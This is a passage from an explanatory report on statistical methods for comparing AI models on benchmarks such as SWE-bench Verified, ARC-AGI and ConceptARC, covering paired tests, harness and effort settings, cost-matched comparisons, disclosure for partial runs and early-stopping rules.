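On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates of how much the top score was too high range from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

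To check the method, they chose the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The model's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The theory behind the correction assumes many tasks, so the correction is less certain to work with 30. A simpler remedy for a small set is to pick the winner on one group of tasks and report its score on another. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes only the luck that varies between runs.

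### Why one error bar per model can mislead

Leaderboards often print an error bar beside each score, and readers compare models by checking whether their bars overlap. Wang argues that one bar per model cannot work for every comparison, because the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores depends on how often the models disagree.

For example, suppose model B solves 60 of 100 tasks, and two other models solve 54 each. One is an earlier version of B that solves nothing B fails, so the two differ on only six tasks, all solved by B, and B's lead is significant (*p* = 0.03). The other comes from a different company and differs from B on 40 tasks, of which B solves 23 and the other model solves 17, so B's lead is not significant (*p* = 0.43). Because both models trail B by six points, error bars short enough to separate B from its earlier version would also wrongly separate it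 from the other company's model.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two models are tied. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this point but reports that the reverse happened more often in its results: the intervals did not overlap, but a paired test found no significant difference. This cannot happen with ordinary 95% intervals and an uncorrected test at the 5% level, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two models' standard errors. It can happen when the researcher corrects the test for comparing many pairs.

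Wang recommends comparing all pairs of models and looking for exceptions. Since the paired variance usually follows the rule of thumb *p*(1 − *p*), a leaderboard could print one typical standard error for differences near each score and flag the pairs whose standard error differs from it.

Another option is to group models that the data cannot separate. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group. Each of the two joint leaders kept first place in only about 30% of the resamples, and the entry in third place came first in 26%. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance, such as two points, and separating models only when the evidence shows a larger gap. This avoids ranking models by differences too small to matter when the test is very large.

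### Neighbours in ARC Prize's 2025 table

In mid-2025, ARC Prize published the scores of 14 systems on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The task-level results are not public, so the p-values below rely on Wang's rule of thumb, using whichever score is closer to 50%. The last comparison is an exception because GPT-4.1-Nano scored zero, so the other system must have solved every task on which their results differ. The rank intervals use a Holm correction over all 91 pairs. Systems that share a letter cannot be told apart.

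| System | Score | Cost per task | p-value against next system | Rank interval | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | $200 | 0.002 | 1 | A |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | 0.76 | 2–4 | B |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | 0.90 | 2–4 | B |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.406 | 0.0001 | 2–4 | B |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (16,000 reasoning tokens) | 40% | $0.366 | 0.38 | 5–8 | C |
| Claude Opus 4 (16,000 reasoning tokens) | 35.7% | $1.25 | 0.62 | 5–8 | C |
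| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.037 | 0.95 | 5–9 | C, D |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.0% | $0.569 | 0.01 | 5–9 | C, D |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 21.2% | $0.046 | 0.25 | 7–11 | D, E |
| Grok 3 Mini (low) | 16.5% | $0.0099 | 0.85 | 9–12 | E, F |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | $0.06 | 0.005 | 9–12 | E, F |
| Grok 3 | 5.5% | $0.0093 | 0.63 | 10–14 | F, G |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | $0.0078 | 0.13 | 12–14 | G |
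| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.0% | $0.002 | | 12–14 | G |

Four of the 13 gaps between neighbours are significant on their own, and two remain significant after the correction. These are o3-preview's lead over o3, which only just passes, and o4-mini's lead over Claude Sonnet 4. Systems further apart in the table are much easier to distinguish, and 72 of the 91 pairs differ. The groups overlap because a system can be indistinguishable from two others that differ from each other, as DeepSeek R1's May version is from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Mini.

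The p-value for o3-preview depends on how many tasks we assume both it and o3 solved. If o3-preview solved every task that o3 solved, the p-value would be below 0.0001. With the least possible overlap, it would be about 0.08. Models tend to solve the same easy tasks, so the true value is probably closer to the lower figure.

Whether a comparison needs correcting also depends on which comparisons the researcher set out to make. ARC Prize suggested that Grok 3 Mini was a modest improvement over much larger general models, and it leads Grok 3, a general model, by 11 points (*p* = 0.003). When this is treated as one of 91 comparisons, the difference narrowly misses significance after correction. A researcher who had planned to test only those two models would not need the correction and could report the difference as significant.

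### The score-and-cost frontier

ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost per task. A system is on the frontier if no other system scores at least as high for less money. Nine of the 14 systems in the 2025 table meet that definition: GPT-4.1-Nano, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3 and o3-preview.

Four of the nine systems on the frontier may not belong there, because each has no clear lead over a cheaper system. Claude Sonnet 4 costs ten times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash and leads it by 6.7 points (*p* = 0.17), while o3 leads the cheaper o4-mini by 2.1 points. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick also have no clear lead over the next cheaper system.

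A system can also miss the frontier by chance. The table puts o3-pro below it because o3-pro scored 1.5 points less than o3, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 11 points in o3's favour to 8 in o3-pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly off the frontier, since o3 cost less and scored nearly 28 points higher.

Costs are uncertain too. If Grok 3 Mini had used 7% fewer tokens, it would have cost less than Grok 3 and displaced it from the frontier. According to ARC Prize's leaderboard notes, some costs are provisional and based on another model's prices. ARC Prize also counts missing answers as wrong, which can put a system that often times out below the frontier.

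The frontier of score against price is also subject to the winner's curse, because the systems on it scored well for their price and some of them were lucky. Anyone with task-level results could resample the tasks many times, redraw the frontier each time and report how often each system is on it.

### Eight models on 100 Bongard problems

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2025) tested eight vision-language models on the 100 original Bongard problems. In the main test, each model had to state the rule for both sides in its own words. In two easier versions, it chose from a list of 100 rules or a list of 10. Each model attempted every problem three times, and the table gives the average number solved.

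| Model | Own words | Choice of 100 | Choice of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

First place for o1, the only reasoning model in the group, is well supported. Wüst and colleagues publish results for each problem, so o1 and Claude can be compared with a paired test. If a problem counts as solved when at least two of the three answers were right, o1 solved about 20 problems in the main test that Claude missed, and Claude solved four that o1 missed. The p-value is about 0.002, low enough to pass the first and strictest step of a Holm correction over the 28 pairs.

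Claude's second place is much less certain. Claude solved roughly 17 problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash missed, and Gemini solved roughly 11 that Claude missed, which gives a p-value of about 0.35. Claude also came second in both multiple-choice versions, but these used the same 100 problems and so add little independent evidence. The lower ranks change with the format. Qwen2VL is sixth in the main test, seventh with 100 choices and fifth with ten.

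The grading makes the small gaps even less certain. GPT-4o judged the written answers, including its own, and agreed with human experts on 91% of a sample of 696. Errors on 9% of answers could account for a six-point gap, though they could also partly cancel out.

In another part of the study, models received the correct pair of concepts and had to say which one applied to each of a problem's 12 images. The other models had three attempts per problem, but o1 had only one. A problem counted as solved if the model classified every image correctly in two of three attempts, which is impossible with a single attempt, so o1's rank here is not directly comparable with the others.

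### Four models on ARCANA

The ranking in ARCANA, the 200-task benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, is much firmer because it has fewer models and larger gaps between them. Chen and colleagues tested four models, all of which had successors by then, at their default effort settings. Each model answered every test input 12 times, three times with each of four prompts. The main score counts an input as solved if any of the 12 answers was right. The paper also reports scores that forgive small slips, such as one or two wrong cells that do not affect the rule.

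| Model | Any of 12 answers, exact | Any of 12 answers, slips forgiven | Average single answer, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% | 8.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 209 test inputs, of which the models solved 101, 61, 39 and 15 under exact grading. Those totals are enough to establish the order, because all six pairwise differences would pass the Holm correction even if no two models had solved any of the same inputs. The weakest result would be Gemini's lead over Grok, 61 to 39 (*p* = 0.04), which only has to meet the loosest Holm threshold, 0.05. Scoring single answers gives the same order.

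The size of GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini is less certain than their order. The lead is 19 points under exact grading and 8 points when slips are forgiven, and a single author decided which errors counted as slips. The 8-point lead is still significant under Wang's rule of thumb (*p* = 0.02).

Chen and colleagues give confidence intervals for the gaps between models and people, but not for the gaps between models. GPT-5.2 trails the human average by 10 points under exact grading, with an interval of 3 to 17, but the model gets 12 chances in that comparison and each person gets one. The gap is about 41 points when the model is scored on its average single answer.

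## Unequal settings and unequal spending

GPT-5.2 comes much closer to people on ARCANA when it is allowed more answers per input, and this change is not due to sampling error. A confidence interval shows how much scores might vary across other tasks or runs under the same conditions, so it cannot show whether those conditions favoured one side.

### Why more tasks do not help

When two models run under different settings, the gap between their scores has three parts:

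*measured gap = gap under equal settings + effect of the unequal settings + sampling error*

Adding tasks reduces only the sampling error. Suppose two models are equally good, but one runs with a setting that adds ten points to its score. If the paired variance is 0.25, a researcher who tests both models on the same 30 tasks will find a significant difference about 19% of the time. The chance is 59% with 120 tasks and 98% with 400. A larger test therefore makes the researcher more likely to report that one model is better when only the settings differ.

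### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games and 13.3% on the 25 public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

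OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the model's reasoning from move to move and replaced the older part of a long conversation with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gain measured on 25 games has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 25-point gain is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so how much each setting contributed is unknown.

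When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The headline scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which preserves reasoning and compacts long conversations. The standard run used "max" effort and the adapter run used "high", so the next table compares the harnesses at equal effort. The adapter score at "none" comes from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a news report on the launch.

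| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 points |

The standard error of a score of 50% on 30 tasks is 9 points, and even the smallest of these gaps is about four times that. The 95% interval for Astra's 62.7% on 55 games runs from about 50% to 74% at its widest. That range only describes how Astra would do on other such games with the standard harness, so it doesn't reflect the fact that the same model could score 98.6% on these 55 games under different settings.

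The harness also changes how much reasoning seems to help. Going from no reasoning phase to maximum effort adds 27 points with the standard harness but only 2 with the adapter, partly because scores with the adapter are already near 100%. The adapter raises scores even when reasoning is set to "none", which is odd because there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably comes from compaction or a fuller record of the game.

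OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% near the top. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW calls Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% the like-for-like comparison, which is still a gain of 55 points. Comparing the two models with the adapter would be just as fair, but the nearest figure for Sol, OpenAI's 38.3%, is for the public games.

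### The case for each harness

ARC Prize describes its standard harness as minimal and provider-neutral. According to OpenAI, the foundation reasoned that a simple harness exposes a model's shortcomings and makes comparisons fairer, whereas companies tune their own harnesses to each model's quirks. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, run them that way. By this argument, a harness that discards that reasoning tests the model under conditions few customers would encounter.

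OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Using the same harness for every model handicaps some more than others. In the December results that Faisal reports, Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, a gap of 48 points. The gap was 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and, going by the foundation's table, about 17 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 on the standard harness may therefore be partly because its score drops less when it loses its reasoning.

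The adapter has the opposite weakness. Each provider designs its own, so a difference between two adapter scores reflects both the models and their providers' engineering. OpenAI advises people who compare models to rely on tests that use its recommended settings. That works for choosing among OpenAI's models, but it doesn't settle how to treat a competitor equally when its interface works differently.

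ARC Prize now rightly publishes both scores and says that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". A company deciding which service to buy should look at the adapter score, because the service includes the adapter's features. A researcher studying how well a model performs with only the notes it saves should look at the standard score. Neither score measures the model alone, since it has to run in some harness.

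Harnesses from outside the big companies can raise scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what happened in the game, and used it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way. The same model has now scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games.

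Part of that last figure comes from extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Sol scored below 80, using a higher effort level, and kept the better result, so a rerun could never lower a score. Reruns alone can't explain the figure, because if a system averages 38.3% per run, keeping the better of two independent runs of every game can raise the average to at most 62%. Most of the rest must come from the harness.

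Karten's *Continual Harness* comes closer to a controlled test, because its two agent programs used the same model and the same interface to the games. But one program stopped after 5,000 actions, or earlier if it spent $100 or took five times as many actions on a level as a person. The other could take up to 10,000 actions.

A researcher with a small budget can check whether a setting matters this much before the main run. Suppose a change of harness turns failure into success on 60% of games and never does the reverse, which is roughly what the adapter did for Astra at medium effort. If the researcher runs 15 games both ways, there is about a 97% chance that at least six will improve, the number needed for significance. A few dozen tasks are therefore enough to detect a harness that halves a score, though too few to separate similar models.

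### Effort, tools and images on ConceptARC

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested models on all 480 ConceptARC items and counted one answer per item. They gave the grids as text or as images, and tested the models with and without permission to write and run Python code. Claude and Gemini had a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, which the researchers chose to roughly match OpenAI's medium effort.

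| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 70.8% | 77.7% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 9.2% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested |
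| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested |

With text input, the reasoning models are far ahead of the three general models at the bottom. Claude, the weakest reasoning model, leads GPT-4o by about 46 points, a gap that would be obvious on 30 tasks. The general models ran at temperature 0 and the reasoning models at 1, and only the general models' prompt included an instruction to write out their reasoning. Both differences should have helped the general models, which did worse at higher temperatures in Beger and colleagues' trials, so unequal settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

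With images and no Python, almost all of that gap disappears. A researcher who ran both models on 30 items as images would expect about two right answers from o3 and none from GPT-4o, and would report no significant difference. If the same puzzles were given as text, the models' scores would differ by about 19 items.

The ranking of the reasoning models depends on effort and tool settings, which are easy to overlook. On text, o3 leads Gemini by 11 points at medium effort but by only 2 at low effort. Access to Python barely changes o3's text score, raises o4-mini's by 7 points and lowers Claude's and Gemini's by 5 or 6. With images, Python multiplies o3's medium-effort score by five. ARC Prize leaves tools off by default.

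Even the answer formats a grader accepts can change which model leads. Beger and colleagues followed ARC Prize in rejecting any grid in the wrong format, such as one with commas between rows, and Gemini led Claude on text tasks by 66.0% to 60.2%. When they accepted such grids, Claude's score rose to 72.5% and Gemini's did not change. The lenient figures are better for judging whether a model can find the rule behind a task, but the strict ones matter more to a programmer whose software has to read the output.

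The comparison with people is also uneven. People scored 73% with one guess, below o3's 77.1%, but they saw images while o3 read text. When given images, o3 scored 29.2% at best. The 91% quoted earlier for people on these items came from a test that allowed three guesses.

Text input also lets a model solve a puzzle in ways that images would not allow. In one task the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's stated rule was to list the least frequent values in ascending order and take the second smallest, which gave the right answer only because of how the task's designers had numbered the colours. Beger and colleagues read the models' stated rules and found that about 27% of o3's correct text answers (with Python) rested on an unintended or wrong rule, so its text score may overstate its grasp of the concepts. The figure for people was about 7%, though this is less certain because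 the researchers could not classify about a fifth of people's rules. With images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of items but produced the right grid on only 29%, so its image score may understate its grasp of the concepts.

### GPT-4o with 8,000 programs per task

GPT-4o's 9% on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, mentioned earlier, came from asking it directly for answers. A few months before that test, Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had obtained 50% from the same model on 100 of these tasks drawn at random. The method had four steps:

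1. GPT-4o read each task as images and text, along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and wrote about 5,000 Python programs that might implement the rule.
2. Software ran the programs on the task's demonstrations, where the right outputs are known.
3. GPT-4o saw what the 12 most promising programs had produced and wrote about 3,000 corrected versions.
4. The programs that got every demonstration right voted on the test output, and the three most popular answers became the submissions.

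GPT-4o scored 48% with two submissions, the official number. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 21.2% on the 400 public tasks. The Wilson interval for 48 out of 100 runs from 38% to 58%, so the difference is clearly significant. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o reasons better than o1-preview, because only GPT-4o got thousands of tries and a program to check them.

More attempts explain only part of the gain. Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. The best prompt solved 30% of tasks with 1,024 programs, so without the correction step it would have needed nearly seven more doublings, or about 100,000 programs, to reach 50%. The first version of the prompt would have needed 1.5 million. Better prompts therefore reduced the computation needed by a factor of fifteen, but developing them was part of six days of human work, which token counts don't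 include.

Reasoning models also improve with more attempts. In ARC Prize's two runs of o3-preview, using about 170 times as much computation raised the score by 12 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling, although a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve.

### Attempts, tokens, dollars or time

The fair number of answers to allow a general model for each answer from a reasoning model depends on what the researcher holds equal. In the earlier GPT-6.2 Astra example, a call reads 5,000 tokens and writes 50,000 with reasoning on or 1,000 with it off.

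| Held equal | Answers without reasoning per answer with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 |
| Tokens read and written | 9 |
| Dollars | 25 |
| Tokens written | 50 |
| Waiting time | 50 in sequence, more in parallel |

Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts measures how good a single answer is. This suits a user who cannot check answers and will act on the one they get, and the official ARC scores use this method. It favours reasoning models, which can test and reject several rules within one attempt.

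Giving each setting the same number of tokens is a good way to test whether one long chain of reasoning uses computation better than many short answers. Prices don't affect the result, but the researcher has to say whether input tokens count toward the total. The comparison works best within one hybrid model, run with and without reasoning, because a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one.

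A buyer will usually want to compare models at equal dollar cost. But the result can change when a company changes its prices, as the repeated revisions of o3-preview's cost showed. It also depends on which costs are included. In a footnote to the Astra results, ARC Prize puts the electricity a human brain uses per game at less than a tenth of a cent, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The first figure covers only energy and the second is a retail price, so a fairer comparison would use the person's wage.

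Giving each model equal time matters when someone is waiting for the answer. General models do well under this rule because they can generate many short answers in parallel, up to the provider's rate limit. Measured time also depends on how busy the servers are, so it is the hardest of these quantities to reproduce.

*ARC-AGI-3* scores a model by counting its moves but not its reasoning or tool calls. According to the paper, this penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people. A model can still think between moves for as long as its budget allows, so a high score shows that it needs little experience of a game, but it may still need a lot of computation.

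Some people want no spending limit at all. Greenblatt argues that generous limits give early warning, because a task that AI can do today at ten times the cost of human labour will probably become much cheaper within a few years. The ARC contest instead holds every entry to the same hardware. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the winning entry that year cost $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's $10,000 cap for commercial models does not equalise spending, since it allows up to $83 per task on 120 tasks and a model may cost far less.

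ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost, which avoids having to choose one budget. But general models get only a single shot at the static benchmarks, so the plot does not show what they could do with a reasoning model's budget.

On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, o3 scored 60.8% and Grok 3 scored 5.5%. One o3 task cost as much as 54 Grok 3 tasks, so matching o3's spending would take nearly six doublings of Grok 3's. At Greenblatt's rate of 3 points per doubling, Grok 3 would reach about 23%. Adding the 13 points that GPT-4o gained from correcting its programs would bring it to about 36%. Both figures are guesses, because they assume that the method works as well for another model on harder tasks. Still, o3's lead is so large that equal spending would probably not reverse it.

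## Reporting a result when the full benchmark cannot be run

Anyone can check whether unequal spending explains o3's lead over Grok 3, because ARC Prize published the cost per task beside each score. Many papers omit even the figures needed to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. A partial run needs more disclosure than a full one because the researchers also chose which tasks to run and when to stop.

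### Current practice and official guidance

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 17% chose at least some of their test items at random, while 12% used only data that was easy to obtain. These figures are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Practice may also have improved since 2024.

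*Best Practice* (2026) is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that includes the United States and Britain. It recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals, choose the number of test items with a power calculation, and keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings. It also recommends preregistration, or agreeing on the method before collecting data.

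Some of this advice fits small benchmarks poorly. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, that leaves 24 to 36 for the comparison. The network adds in a footnote that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages, so a researcher could tune on ten tasks and keep 110 for the final score. The network also advises running several trials per item, but on a fixed budget, new tasks reduce the error more than repeats do. The network leaves open whether cheaper, reduced versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

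In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft of voluntary guidelines in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results and, according to the news site ExecutiveGov, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. In its February report on statistical models, NIST says evaluators should state which one they used to calculate the uncertainty and what it assumes.

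Some conferences ask authors similar questions. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces an author checklist that requires error bars, or an equivalent, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. Authors must state what variation the bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also warns against symmetric bars that include impossible values, as the Wald interval does for very high and very low scores.

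### ARC Prize's publication rules

ARC Prize caps the cost of a run, runs each test once and marks missing answers as wrong. If timeouts or other faults prevent a reliable run at some effort level, it may omit that level, but it promises to say which level it omitted and why. For the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, it publishes the model's outputs, costs, run times and individual task scores. If it tests a model before its public release, it publishes the results no later than 30 days after that release, and sponsors cannot delay or block a bad score.

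A "preview" label on the leaderboard means that a result is unofficial and may come from incomplete testing, according to ARC Prize's notes. One footnote marks an ARC-AGI-2 score as an estimate from partial results. The label would be more useful if it gave the number of missing tasks, because a score missing two tasks is much more reliable than one missing 80.

The policy does not call for error bars. Readers can calculate an interval for any score because the set sizes are public, but they cannot run a paired test on the semi-private tasks. The foundation could make that possible without revealing any puzzles by publishing results for each task under an anonymous number.

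### Wrong, excluded or bounded

When answers are missing, ARC Prize marks them wrong in some runs and withholds other runs. Its policy doesn't specify how many missing answers justify withholding a run.

Marking missing answers wrong makes sense when the score is meant to describe a service, because a customer whose request times out gets no answer. It makes less sense when the tester ran out of money or hit a rate limit, because the score then partly measures the tester's budget.

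Withholding an unfinished run avoids publishing a misleading number, but it also discards reliable information. The unfinished run of o3 at high effort showed that the model could solve at least 30 of 100 tasks. Withheld runs are also likely to be those with the most reasoning, since ARC Prize sees more timeouts at higher effort. A chart of score against effort may therefore omit the highest effort levels, where readers most want to know whether extra reasoning still helps.

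Worst-case bounds keep all the information, but a model can't be ranked when its bounds are far apart. A sensible compromise is to publish the lower bound as the score, counting missing answers as wrong, and to print the upper bound and the number of missing answers beside it. With three of 120 answers missing, the bounds differ by only 2.5 percentage points, which hardly matters.

To compare two models, the researcher can run the sign test twice, counting missing answers as failures the first time and as successes the second. If the same model leads significantly both times, the missing answers cannot have created its lead.

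The same problem occurs in other fields. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to screen scientific literature, recommends counting null and invalid outputs and stating the rule for scoring them. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) reports that some of its experiments had "slightly less than 100 responses" because of interface failures. An exact count for each experiment would let readers calculate the bounds.

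### What a partial run should disclose

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers drew the tasks, and when they fixed the list | A random draw supports claims about the whole benchmark. A list that predates the run rules out choosing tasks by their results. |
| Task identifiers | Others can check for an easy subset, or test another model on the same tasks. |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at a favourable moment raises the rate of false positives. |
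| Tasks attempted and answers returned, for each model | These counts give the worst-case bounds. |
| Runs and attempts per task, and how they were combined | The best of two attempts and the average of two runs are different scores. |
| Model version, effort, harness, tools, input format, and token and time limits | Any of these can change a score by more than its standard error. |
| Tokens used, prices and total cost | Readers can see unequal spending, and token counts stay valid when prices change. |
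| Every model's result on every task | Readers can count discordant tasks and run their own tests. |
| Paired difference with its interval, and the wins and losses | These show how large the gap may be and how strong the evidence is. |
| Smallest gap the test was likely to find | Readers can tell a close contest from a test that was too small. |

Most of these items take no extra work to report, because the harness already records them. The exception is the date of the task list, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Posting the list and the random seed in a public repository before the first model call is enough to establish that date.

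If a report has room for only one addition to the two scores, it should be the number of tasks that each model solved and the other did not. Those two counts and the total number of tasks are enough to run a sign test and to calculate the paired difference and its standard error.

### When to stop

Suppose two models are equally good and a researcher applies the exact sign test once, after 20 discordant tasks. The researcher will wrongly declare a winner about 4% of the time. If the researcher instead checks after every task and stops at the first significant lead, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner by the twentieth discordant task rises to about 11%. Stopping this way also tends to exaggerate the lead, even when one model really is better, because an early lead of six to none would often have shrunk with more tasks.

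The risk of a false statement grows with the number of models compared and the number of times the ranking is checked. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times during each run. Methods designed to produce false statements in at most 5% of runs produced at least one in 30% to 51% of runs.

Easy tasks tend to finish first, so any check during a run should cover the first tasks in the random order, and only once all of them have finished.

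The simplest valid rule is to fix the number of tasks in advance and check the results only at the end. A researcher who wants to be able to stop early can plan a small number of checks and apply a stricter significance threshold at each. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, known in clinical trials as group sequential testing, to AI benchmarks. Its experiments add 100 examples at a time, which is too many for ARC, but the principle also works on small sets. With two planned checks, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 at each keeps the total false-alarm rate below 5%.

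With an anytime-valid test, evaluators can check the result after every task. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains these tests as a form of betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the models are equally good. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore evidence against the claim at the 5% level.

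For discordant tasks, one such gambler estimates A's chance of winning the next one as (A's wins + 1) / (discordant tasks so far + 2). After each discordant task, the gambler's money is multiplied by twice the chance given to the model that won. After *m* straight wins for one model the gambler has

*2ᵐ / (m + 1)*

units, which first exceeds 20 at eight wins (256 / 9, or about 28). The freedom to look at any time costs two extra wins when the leader has lost no tasks, and more when it has lost some:

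| Tasks lost | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed, one check at the end | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Wins needed, two planned checks | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Wins needed, a check after every task | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the interval around the estimate is narrower than a chosen width, or once more data barely narrows it. The software requires tasks to be in random order. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned calls each, it would have cut the number of calls by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average.

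Those savings are unlikely to carry over to a few dozen ARC tasks. Each trial planned ten runs of about 200 items, so there were many repeat runs that could be skipped. Pilditch's target was a 97% interval five percentage points wide. Reaching it with a score of 50% and one run per task would take about 1,900 tasks.

Running out of money is a legitimate reason to stop if the tasks run in random order and the decision to stop does not depend on which model is ahead. The report should still give the original target number of tasks, so that readers know the run ended early.

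### A model report for 40 tasks

Miller puts the figures he recommends in two tables, one for the models' scores and one for the difference between them. Printing the difference also helps readers catch errors. In Miller's opening example, one invented model scores 83.6% and the other 87.7%, but the difference is printed as −3.1 points. A later table has the correct second score, 86.7%.

The following report uses both tables for an invented comparison between a reasoning model, R, and a general model, G.

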